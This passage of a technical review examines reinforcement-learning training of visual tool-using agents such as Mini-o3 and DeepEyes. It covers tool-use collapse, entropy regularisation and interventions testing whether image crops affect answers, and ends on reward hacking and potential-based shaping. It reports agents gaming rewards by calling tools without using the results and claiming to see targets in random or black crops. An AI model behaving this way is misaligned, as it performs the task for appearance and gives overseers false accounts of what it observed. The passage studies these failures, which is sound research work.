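Other choices in Mini-o3 mattered about as much. Accuracy on the hard part fell to 35.8% without the difficult training questions and to 25.4% without the example rollouts. When Lai and colleagues allowed up to 12 million pixels per image instead of 1 million, the model averaged one turn per question and scored 36.1%. The plain reward therefore sustained tool use only with suitable examples, questions and image sizes.

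### Tool-use collapse on spatial questions

Kim and colleagues trained the finished Mini-o3 agent further on a different kind of task, using 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of ordinary photographs, such as which of two objects is higher or which way a person is facing. They tested it on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions of this kind, and averaged the results of eight attempts at each. They stopped training at 100 steps because accuracy had begun to oscillate.

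With an outcome reward, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%, but the agent almost stopped cropping, which Kim and colleagues call tool-use collapse. They compared this training with four other ways of training the same agent:

| Training | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Rollouts with a crop, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 59.2% | 20% → 2% |
| Tools banned | 58.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Gated bonus from DeepEyes | 59.9% | 20% → 100% |
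| Entropy regularisation | 62.9% | 20% → 3% |
| Entropy regularisation, tools banned | 57.8% | 0% → 0% |

The bonus made every rollout use a tool but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points over the outcome reward. Banning tools in both training and testing lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, even though the agent trained with the outcome reward had almost stopped using them.

Kim and colleagues suggest that tool use collapses because a rollout with a crop is harder to complete than a direct answer. The agent has to choose a box, interpret a second image and combine it with the first. Their training included Mini-o3's mask and a correction for GRPO's bias toward short responses, but neither prevented the collapse. Tool use also collapsed on a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, falling from about 40% to nearly zero.

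With the curiosity reward from *Pixel Reasoner*, tool use rose to nearly 100% within 20 steps, again with little gain in accuracy. This is surprising because the bonus disappears once 30% of the rollouts on a question use a tool. Something else must have raised tool use beyond that point, and Kim and colleagues don't identify it.

### Entropy regularisation

For each token that a model writes, the entropy is

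$$\mathcal{H}=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If it splits its probability 95% to 5% between two tokens, the entropy is 0.20, and an even split gives 0.69. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, because it keeps strengthening whatever has already succeeded. The rollouts on a question then become more alike, and the agent stops discovering alternatives.

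Entropy regularisation adds the average entropy to the training objective:

$$J=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda_t\,\bar{\mathcal{H}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average over all tokens the model writes in a rollout, and $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of the term at step $t$. The term doesn't change the reward, and it favours variety in everything the model writes, whether or not the rollout contains a tool call.

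Kim and colleagues found that a small fixed coefficient had no effect, while a large one led to mixed languages and endless repetition. They therefore adjust it during training:

$$\lambda_t=0.03\cdot\max(0.9-\mathcal{H}_t,\;0)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the average entropy of the current batch. At an entropy of 0.5 the coefficient is 0.012, and at 0.9 or above it is zero. The target is fairly high, since an entropy of 0.9 is equivalent to an even choice among about two and a half tokens.

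The adaptive coefficient follows *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which uses a more elaborate version for text models. It sets the target as a fraction of the model's initial entropy, which varies with the model, the data and the sampling settings. It also gives harder questions a larger coefficient and easy ones none, because stronger regularisation improved accuracy on hard mathematics problems and reduced it on easy ones. A four-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on four mathematics tests with this method, compared with 43.9% with ordinary GRPO. A rival method that limits updates to certain tokens reached 50.1%, so most of this gain is possible without an entropy term.

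High entropy is not a reliable sign of a good model. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy closely tracks the diversity of a text model's responses, but its correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following test. When they held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose and ended higher than in ordinary training.

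Jin and colleagues also found that entropy falls further when the training data is less diverse. The 1,200 spatial questions are few and similar, so the plain run may have lost more variety than it would have on broader data, making the entropy term look more useful. Kim and colleagues report no run with the entropy term on the larger spatial dataset.

### More crops in the same places

Kim and colleagues tested whether the agents explored differently by sampling 50 rollouts for each training question from checkpoints at step 40, when the agents still cropped fairly often. They measured the average overlap, as intersection over union (IoU), between crops made for the same question. The IoU was 0.554 with the outcome reward, 0.557 with the bonus and 0.494 with entropy regularisation. The bonus produced about three times as many crops as the outcome reward, but they overlapped with each other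 about as much.

When asked in one example whether a man is facing the dressing room or the baby, the agent trained with the outcome reward mostly cropped the man's upper body, while the entropy-regularised agent also cropped the stroller. On average, though, the difference is modest. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 0.554 when one is shifted sideways by 29% of its width, and 0.494 when the shift is 34%. The crops matched the nouns in the question about equally well under all three methods, so the wider search didn't lead to more crops of irrelevant objects.

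The reasoning before each crop also became more repetitive under the outcome reward and the bonus, and stayed more varied with the entropy term. It grew steadily shorter with the bonus. These measurements confirm that the entropy term increased variety, but not that variety caused the gain in accuracy. The term acts directly on the text and box coordinates, so it would make both more varied even if the new crops were useless.

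### Tools as temporary support

Kim and colleagues conclude that tools serve as temporary scaffolding. Crops made early in training expose the agent to more of the evidence in each image. The agent learns from them to reason better about the whole image and can then work without them.

The best evidence for this is that the entropy term added 3.7 points with tools but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points without them. A run that applied the term for only the first 60 steps still reached 62.5%. The finished agent cropped in about 3% of its training rollouts. If it cropped equally rarely in the test, those crops could have added at most three points, and at least some of the gain must have come from what the agent learned earlier.

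Banning crops may have had effects beyond removing visual evidence. Mini-o3 had already learned to solve problems by cropping, so the ban forced it to work in an unfamiliar way. Tool use also gives a rollout more turns, and so more room for variety. Returning random patches instead of the requested crops would separate these effects from the value of the evidence, but Kim and colleagues don't report running that experiment.

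Several of the gaps are also small. Kim and colleagues report one result for each training method, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs. Their main evidence that early tool use helped the plain agent is a 1.1-point drop from banning tools, which could easily be chance. The 3.7-point gain from entropy regularisation is harder to dismiss, but it compares the agent's best 3DSRBench score during training (62.9%) with the level at which they say the plain run settled (59.2%). Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score tends to inflate the result.

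The scoring is also uncertain. A judge model matched each response to one of the answer options. People checked 128 of its decisions for each of three methods and disagreed with 2.3% for the plain agent, 6.25% for the bonus agent and 5.47% for the entropy-regularised agent. Kim and colleagues don't say whether these errors raised or lowered the scores.

They also tested the trained agents on CV-Bench-3D, which has 1,200 questions about depth and distance. Separately, they repeated the comparison on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, with an agent called OpenThinkIMG that can read text, detect objects and outline regions.

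| Training | CV-Bench-3D | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.6% | not reported |
| Outcome reward only | 76.7% | 46.34% |
| Gated bonus | 74.5% | 47.23% |
| Entropy regularisation | 78.8% | 48.78% |

Entropy regularisation scored highest on both tests. On CV-Bench-3D, it answered about 14 more questions correctly than the starting agent, while the bonus agent's score fell by 3.1 points, which is clearer evidence that forced tool use can do harm. All four versions scored below the 82.9% reported for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which Lai and colleagues built Mini-o3. Entropy regularisation therefore recovered only part of the ability that the model seems to have lost when it became a cropping agent.

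The three methods ranked in the same order on the medical questions, and tool use again fell except with the bonus. But the percentages correspond to 209, 213 and 220 correct answers out of the 451 questions in the standard test set, a difference of only 11 questions between the best and worst methods. Kim and colleagues report no medical run with tools banned, so this experiment doesn't test whether the gain depends on access to tools.

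### Tasks that need the tool

Kim and colleagues found that the objects in V* are mostly tiny, while those in 3DSRBench vary widely in size. An agent can often answer a spatial question, such as which of two people is nearer, from the full photograph without using tools. But it has to enlarge a tiny object such as a street sign, so an outcome reward alone can keep a competent agent cropping on V*.

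Such an agent may still crop too rarely. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines 370 questions from V*, HR-Bench 4K and the hard part of VisualProbe that Qwen2.5-VL failed without tools, both before and after reinforcement learning, and that the trained model also failed with tools available. The trained model made no tool call on 271 of them. Some of the questions may have been too hard for the model even with a good crop, but these failures give reason to doubt that a decline in tool use is harmless.

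Longer training could also change the comparison. Zhao, Lin and colleagues attribute the loss of tool use to weak incentives and unstable training, and argue that it isn't evidence that tools are unhelpful. Their tool bonus helped only after step 500, whereas Kim and colleagues stopped at step 100. The step counts aren't directly comparable because each step in *PyVision-RL* used only 16 questions, but a benefit that appears late would be easy to miss in a short run.

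Images that need rotating are a harder case for the plain reward. When Dong and colleagues rewarded only the answer, their agent often guessed from the original image or zoomed in once without changing its prediction. Adding the gated bonus raised the score by 8.5 points on rotated documents and 0.7 on 3DSRBench. Part of the difference may be because Dong's agent had no example rollouts to learn from, while Mini-o3 could already crop. Kim and colleagues tested entropy regularisation only on spatial and medical questions, so it is unknown whether it would lead an agent to rotate upside-down pages it can't read.

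## Do the tool calls affect the answers?

Most of the evidence for and against shaped rewards consists of accuracy scores, which don't show what the tools contributed. An agent trained with a tool bonus may score higher because it learned to use its image crops, as supporters of the bonus assume, or because the same training made it better at answering without them.

Researchers test this by removing the tools and checking whether accuracy drops, or by keeping the tools and changing the images they return.

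### Testing each checkpoint twice

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO and an outcome reward on about 15,000 questions. Qwen3-VL-8B had learned to crop before its release, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. Every 80 updates, they tested each model on V*, both versions of HR-Bench and the three levels of VisualProbe, once with the crop tool and once with no mention of it.

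| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Effect of the tool, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% → 63.4% | 41.9% → 65.4% | −6.4 → +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% | +8.3 → +4.9 |

The last column uses unrounded scores. The improvement with the tool equals the improvement without it plus the change in the tool's effect, which is 15.0 + 8.4 = 23.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 16.3 − 3.3 = 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL.

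To summarise the whole of training, Ma, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$S_{\text{tool}}=\frac{\int|\Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)|\,dt}{\int|f_{\text{wo}}(t)|\,dt+\int|\Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)|\,dt}$$

where $f_{\text{wo}}(t)$ is the change in tool-free accuracy since the start and $\Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)$ is the change in the tool's effect. The share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.31. They conclude that most of the improvement came from the models getting better at answering without tools.

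The formula uses absolute values, so the share can be high even if the tool became less useful. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 mostly reflects a decline in the tool's benefit, because the model learned to answer more questions without cropping. The tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at the start, and about three quarters of the final change only reversed that loss. A tool can also be useful when the share is low. Qwen3-VL still gained 4.9 points from cropping after training, although training hadn't increased that gain.

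Ma, Zhang and colleagues also trained both models without the tool. When tested without tools, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% after training without the tool and 68.1% after training with it, though the paper's appendix gives the latter figure as 69.3%, as in the table. Practice with crops therefore barely changed how well the models read a whole photograph. This counts against the idea of tools as temporary support, which Kim and colleagues based on their entropy experiment. However, their questions were about spatial layout, and their gain appeared only with the entropy term.

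These runs also allow a more practical comparison between a model trained and tested with the tool and one trained and tested without it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.4% with the tool and 64.4% without it, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the tool helped. Qwen3-VL, which could already crop images, clearly benefited from the tool, scoring 74.2% with it and 67.8% without it.

### Gains and harms on 100 questions

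A small overall effect could mean that the tool changes few answers, or that it makes nearly as many answers wrong as it corrects. To tell these cases apart, Ma, Zhang and colleagues group questions by whether the model answers them correctly without the tool and whether it calls the tool when given access.

Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools. With the crop tool available, the results might be:

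| Answer without the tool | With the tool available | Questions | Answers that change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agent crops | 20 | 6 become right | Call gain, +6 |
| Wrong | Agent doesn't crop | 20 | 2 become right | Schema gain, +2 |
| Right | Agent crops | 30 | 3 become wrong | Call harm, −3 |
| Right | Agent doesn't crop | 30 | 1 becomes wrong | Schema harm, −1 |

The schema, the tool's description in the prompt, can change an answer even if the agent never calls the tool. With the tool available, the agent correctly answers 8 of the 40 questions it had failed without the tool and 56 of the 60 it had answered correctly. Its score rises from 60 to 64, a net effect of +4.

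The general formula follows in the same way. Let $F$ be the questions the model fails without tools and $S$ those it answers correctly. Accuracy with the tool is $P(F)P(\text{right}\mid F)+P(S)P(\text{right}\mid S)$, and accuracy without it is $P(S)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$G=P(F)\,P(\text{right}\mid F)-P(S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid S)$$

Splitting each part by whether the agent made a call, $c$, or no call, $\bar c$, gives the four terms:

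$$\begin{aligned}G={}&P(F)P(c\mid F)P(\text{right}\mid c,F)+P(F)P(\bar c\mid F)P(\text{right}\mid \bar c,F)\\&-P(S)P(c\mid S)P(\text{wrong}\mid c,S)-P(S)P(\bar c\mid S)P(\text{wrong}\mid \bar c,S)\end{aligned}$$

In the example, the model fails 40% of questions without the tool, crops on 50% of those, and then answers correctly 30% of the time, so the call gain is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06. If training halves only the share of questions the model fails without the tool, the call gain falls to 0.03, even though the agent crops as well as before.

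Training mainly reduced the harm from tool calls. On questions the models could answer without the tool, the share of calls that ended in a wrong answer fell from 39.8% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.7% to 6.8% for Qwen3-VL. On questions the models failed without the tool, calls didn't become clearly more successful. The success rate went from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases.

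The evidence that the agents' cropping didn't improve is weaker than the evidence that harms fell. As a model improves, the questions it still fails get harder, so a constant success rate may hide better cropping. Success with calls rose considerably on the questions that the models failed at the start, but by then they could answer many of these without cropping. It barely rose on the ones they still failed without the tool, but those are the hardest of the original failures.

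Some of the call gains also had little to do with the crop. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro examined all 269 call gains at the end of training. They agreed that the crop had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

The measured benefit of a tool also depends on how the test removes it. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues described the tool to the untrained models but blocked its use, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL, compared with not mentioning it. Comparing tool use with that condition would overstate the tool's benefit, because it would count recovery from the drop caused by the description as a gain from the tool.

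### Missed calls and the effect of a bonus

Qwen2.5-VL kept failing 271 questions without calling the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues labelled a random 100 of them and judged that the model should have cropped the image in 82. They also labelled the 99 questions that it kept failing despite calling the tool. The crop was wrong in 52 of these, right but followed by a wrong answer in 37, and right but still hard to read in 10.

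If the sample is representative, the model should have cropped on about 220 of the 271 questions. Calls succeeded on only 13% of the questions the model failed without tools, and at that rate, cropping on all 220 would have corrected about 30 of them. The argument for a tool bonus is therefore weaker than the figure of 220 alone would suggest.

The appendix reports a run with such a bonus, which added 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, both on questions it failed without the tool and on questions it could already answer. Call gain and call harm both rose, and each call was only slightly more likely to correct a failure. The bonus had little effect on Qwen3-VL. In this experiment, the bonus mostly changed how often the agent cropped, as critics of tool bonuses would expect.

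Finished agents show similar offsetting effects. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* compares DeepEyesV2 with the same model told to reason in text only. On the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the tools changed 9.3% of answers from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong. The paper also reports that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by at least one of two tool-free models, as were 96.0% of those Thyme solved. These percentages overstate the overlap somewhat, because each problem gets two tool-free attempts, one of them by a separately trained model.

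### Replacing what the tool returns

Removing a tool also removes the text an agent writes when calling it. Before cropping an image, the agent writes what it is looking for and where, which may help it answer even if it ignores the crop. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, separate the effect of this text from the effect of the crop with three interventions on six released models. They remove the tools, replace every crop in a rollout, or replace a single crop and keep everything before it fixed.

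For the second intervention, the program returns a region of the same shape from a random place in the photograph. The V* results are:

| Agent | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real → random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
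| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 |

DeepEyes cropped about once per question and scored the same whatever the tool returned. Thyme's stable score is much weaker evidence that tool results don't affect answers, because Thyme hardly ever called a tool and the intervention therefore rarely affected it.

Mini-o3 kept requesting new crops when it received random ones, and because the new crops were also random, it reached the limit of 12 calls in 84.8% of its rollouts. A rollout that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. In one rollout about the material of a glove, Mini-o3 tried another region when the crop didn't show the glove. When DeepEyes received random noise for the same question, it described the glove as looking like rubber.

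Wang, Peng and colleagues repeated the test but made each agent answer when it reached the limit, to separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of not answering. Accuracy recovered to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 36.6% for Mini-o3. They attribute at least part of the remaining drop to the loss of useful evidence.

Much of that drop must have another cause, because all three agents scored above 80% with no crops. Real crops raised Mini-o3's accuracy by only 5.5 points, while random crops lowered it by 51, even when the agent had to answer. A long series of irrelevant images seems to confuse the agent or make it rely less on the full photograph. The test shows that crops affect Mini-o3's answers, but it greatly exaggerates how much they help.

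Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether agents use what is in their crops. They replaced the first crop on V* questions with either the correct region or a random one, then checked whether the agent's next response correctly reported the target as present or missing. DeepEyes reported seeing the target in 98.8% of the random crops and 98.0% of plain black images. CodeV made the opposite mistake, reporting that the target was not visible in 87.9% of the correct crops. CodeV also had the highest rates of faithful tool use in Hou and colleagues' comparison, so an agent can evidently learn to crop the right place without learning to recognise what is there.

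### Visual Evidence Gain

The third intervention measures the effect of a single crop. Wang, Peng and colleagues interrupt the model's reasoning with a probe like TACO's and read off the probability of each answer option. The probability gap is

$$g=P(\text{correct option})-P(\text{most likely wrong option})$$

They measure it before the call, after the real crop and after a random crop, using the same call each time. Visual Evidence Gain is the difference between the two changes:

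$$\mathrm{VEG}=(g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{before}})-(g_{\text{random}}-g_{\text{before}})=g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{random}}$$

Suppose that before cropping the street sign, the model gives the correct number a probability of 0.45 and the most likely wrong one 0.35, a gap of 0.10. After the real crop the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, a gap of 0.85. After a random crop they are 0.60 and 0.25, a gap of 0.35. The real crop raises the gap by 0.75 and the random crop raises it by 0.25, so the Visual Evidence Gain is the difference, 0.50.

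On V*, DeepEyes's gap rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of its apparent benefit came from making the call. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap rose by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one. Mini-o3's gap rose by 0.11 after a real crop and 0.05 after a random one.

A crop can also have no measurable effect because the model is already confident in the answer. When the gap before a call is above 0.95, even a perfect crop can add very little. The gap was above 0.95 before 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, and the average gain on its other calls was 0.55.

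### Four groups of rollouts

Wang, Peng and colleagues use these measurements to sort rollouts into four groups:

- No call: the agent answers directly.
- Calling without looking: the gap is above 0.95 before the first call, or no call has a Visual Evidence Gain of at least 0.01.
- Looking without planning: at least one crop helps, but the agent keeps calling after the gap passes 0.95 or uses up its calls.
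- Calibrated: at least one crop helps and the agent stops in time.

The table gives the share of V* rollouts in each group, the accuracy gained from having tools, and how much of that gain came from calibrated rollouts.

| Agent | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Gain from tools, in points | Part from calibrated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
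| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

For DeepEyes, every test points the same way. It called tools without using what came back in 72.8% of rollouts and used them well in 7.9%, and random crops didn't lower its accuracy. (The share without a call may be too high, since Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the same model called a tool on every V* question.)

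The name of the second group is misleading for Qwen3-VL-8B. The group contains 70.7% of the agent's rollouts, nearly the same share as for DeepEyes, but the agent's accuracy collapsed when it was given random crops. This suggests that it uses its crops but often requests them when its confidence is already high. A call penalty might remove those calls with little loss of accuracy, whereas DeepEyes would first need to learn to use its crops.

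Wang, Peng and colleagues emphasise that the calibrated rollouts account for most of the accuracy gained from tools. This is partly true by definition, because Visual Evidence Gain measures movement towards the correct answer, and a rollout can count as calibrated only if a crop moved the model that way. More surprisingly, Mini-o3 gained 1.9 points in rollouts classed as calling without looking. The researchers explain that the tool-free answers came from separate rollouts, so answers with and without tools can differ by chance. On 191 questions, 1.9 points is fewer than four answers.

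The cut-offs matter more for some agents than for others. When the researchers raised the cut-off for being sure from 0.80 to 0.99, Mini-o3's calibrated share rose from 33.0% to 52.4%, while DeepEyes's stayed between 7.3% and 8.9%. The agents' ranking didn't change.

### Questions that require the crop

V* is a poor test of whether crops affect the answers, because all six agents score at least 80% on it without tools. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about details that a person can't make out at a glance in crowded street views, shelves, maps and documents. In 99% of the questions, the target covers at most 1% of the image. The team tested nine large models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and replaced the returned crops with black images of the same size.

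| Test | Range over nine models, black crops | Range over nine models, real crops |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 75.9% to 87.4% | 91.6% to 97.4% |
| VisualNeedle | 6.7% to 15.3% | 11.4% to 56.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% on VisualNeedle without tools, 12.0% with black crops and 56.0% with real ones. Black crops lowered its score by only 4.3 points compared with no tools, so nearly all of the 44-point difference between real and black crops comes from what the real crops showed. Even on V*, the model scored 13 points higher with real crops than with black ones.

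Making more tool calls didn't mean using them better. GPT-5.4 averaged 11 crops per question and scored 31.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged fewer than four. Chen and colleagues selected questions that require a close look, so the results don't measure how often crops matter in ordinary use. But they show that when crops have little effect on an agent's answers on V*, the test may be as much the cause as the agent.

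### Is outcome-only training to blame?

Wang, Peng and colleagues suggest that outcome-only reinforcement learning causes both faults because its reward doesn't distinguish useful crops from useless ones or discourage extra calls. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

The results of Wang, Peng and colleagues fit their own hypothesis poorly. DeepEyes, the clearest case of an agent that calls the tool but ignores the crop, learned with the gated tool bonus of Zheng and colleagues, not from an outcome reward alone. Mini-o3 did learn from an outcome reward, and it has the largest calibrated share of the four agents. Wang, Peng and colleagues also suggest that "rewarding tool-calling behavior" strengthens calls that ignore the crop, which is an argument against a tool bonus. But the comparison doesn't show that the bonus caused the problem, since Mini-o3 also had example rollouts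 and harder training questions.

Experiments that hold more of the training fixed suggest that the problem often starts before reinforcement learning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 example rollouts, some of which show the agent noticing that a crop has missed the target. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly recognised whether the target was present in 94.5% of replaced crops. Removing both their question selection and their reward for direct answers lowered this only to 91.9%. Skipping only the examples lowered it to 51.9%, and the agent claimed to see the target in nearly every random crop, much like DeepEyes.

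Peng and colleagues' comparison of several rewards comes closest to testing the hypothesis. Most of their model's tool calls already failed to help before any reinforcement learning. The outcome reward seems to have left this problem mostly unfixed, while a reward for useful crops fixed much of it.

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, varied the returned image instead of the reward. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 rollouts, one with the crops and one with a short text in their place saying that the program had skipped the image. They tested each version the way they had trained it. The version with crops scored 78.5% on V* and 69.3% on HR-Bench 4K, and the version without them scored 78.0% and 73.1%. They conclude that the useful part of a call is its text, which states where to look and what to find.

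That conclusion is too strong for these results. The untrained model scored 80.6% on V* when it answered directly, so neither version had learned to benefit from tools there. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* offers some independent support for one agent, DeepEyesV2. Deleting the results of the agent's tool calls but keeping the calls did not change whether it answered correctly on 90.0% of real-world questions. Deleting the calls but keeping the results left correctness unchanged on 82.8% of questions, no more than when the agent had no tools at all.

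In the reinforcement learning that followed, with identical settings, the model that received crops stopped calling tools by step 300, while the one that received only the text still called them in about 75% of rollouts at the end. A high rate of tool use can therefore persist even when no call returns an image, so it is not evidence that an agent uses the images its tools return.

Researchers could test the hypothesis properly by training the same fine-tuned model on the same questions, with the same tools and number of steps, and changing only the reward: correctness alone, correctness with a bonus for tool use, or correctness with credit for crops that help. Each reward would need several runs, because many of the differences in this literature amount to a few test questions. Researchers would measure Visual Evidence Gain before training and at regular checkpoints, on V* and on questions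 like those in *VisualNeedle*.

If outcome-only training causes agents to ignore their crops, the share of calls without looking should rise during the first run and stay lower in the third. If the share is high from the start and stays high, changing the example rollouts would probably help more than changing the reward. If it rises most in the run with the bonus, the bonus is the more likely explanation for DeepEyes. A further run on questions that the model can't answer without a close look would show whether an outcome reward is enough to make it use the crops when it needs them.

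## Do penalties stop reward hacking or move it elsewhere?

The CodeVision agent scored much lower on V* when Guo and colleagues removed its three penalties, but they didn't count how often either version cheated. A higher score can't show whether a penalty ended a shortcut or pushed the agent towards another one. Theoretical results answer part of the question by showing that one kind of added reward can't create a new shortcut, and why a list of penalties almost never rules out every shortcut.

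### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward whenever it moved towards the goal and lost none when it moved away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which measures how far the agent has got. Moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ then adds

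$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, progress earns reward and losing that progress costs the same amount.

Suppose an agent answers the street-sign question in three steps, with $\gamma=1$:

| Step | Potential before → after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crop the sign | 0 → 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Write down the number | 0.4 → 0.7 | +0.3 |
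| Give the answer | 0.7 → 0 | −0.7 |

The added rewards sum to zero. They also sum to zero for an agent that answers at once, or that crops the sky and guesses. The agent gets encouragement along the way, but only the answer affects its total. In general, every potential except the first and last cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

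If the final potential is zero, the shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return, which the agent can't influence. The best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) is therefore the same with or without the shaping.

A flat tool bonus has no such guarantee, because the agent keeps it at the end. With a bonus of 0.2 per crop, a wrong answer after six crops earns 1.2 and a correct direct answer earns 1.0. A flat penalty can change the best policy too. Suppose one crop raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 85%. With a penalty of 0.2 per call, cropping earns 0.65 on average and answering directly earns 0.70, so the agent earns more by not using a helpful tool. Skipping the crop is the right result only if a call costs the operator that much.

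*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, though a flat bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment.

A language agent's conversation only grows, so the agent can't return to an earlier state as the bicycle could. For such an agent, the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies depends on the potential returning to zero at the last step. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026), which trains robot-control models, seems to miss this condition. It adds a bonus for successful attempts that differ from the others in their group, and states that the best policies don't change because the bonus is potential-based. But the potential starts at zero and ends at the value of the bonus, so the shaping rewards add up to the bonus instead of zero. A policy that succeeds slightly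 less often, but in more varied ways, could then score higher than one that succeeds more often.

Even a correct potential would do nothing in standard GRPO, which gives each rollout a single total reward. All rollouts on a question start from the same state, so the shaping shifts every total by the same amount and cancels out when GRPO compares them, as a penalty does when every rollout incurs it. Wiewiora (2011) helps explain why. For several common algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates of each action's value, which gives the learner a head start without changing its goal. GRPO keeps no such estimates. The bonuses and penalties added to a vision agent's total reward can affect its training only because they are not potential-based, so the theorem does not cover them.

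### Why a list of penalties leaves gaps

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely optimise an imperfect reward. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

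so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable. When it scores one outcome above another, the difference is at least one room, and the omitted kitchen can at most cancel that difference.

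That proxy is safe because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model instead assigns probabilities to its actions, and training shifts them gradually. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such policies are available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

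In the street sign example, suppose that giving no answer has a true value and a proxy reward of 0, and that a correct answer from a good crop has 1 for both. Cropping the sky and guessing has a true value of 0.4 but a proxy reward of 0.6. An agent that gives no answer half the time and a correct answer from a good crop the other half averages 0.5 on both measures. If it switches to cropping the sky and guessing, its proxy reward rises to 0.6 and its true value falls to 0.4.

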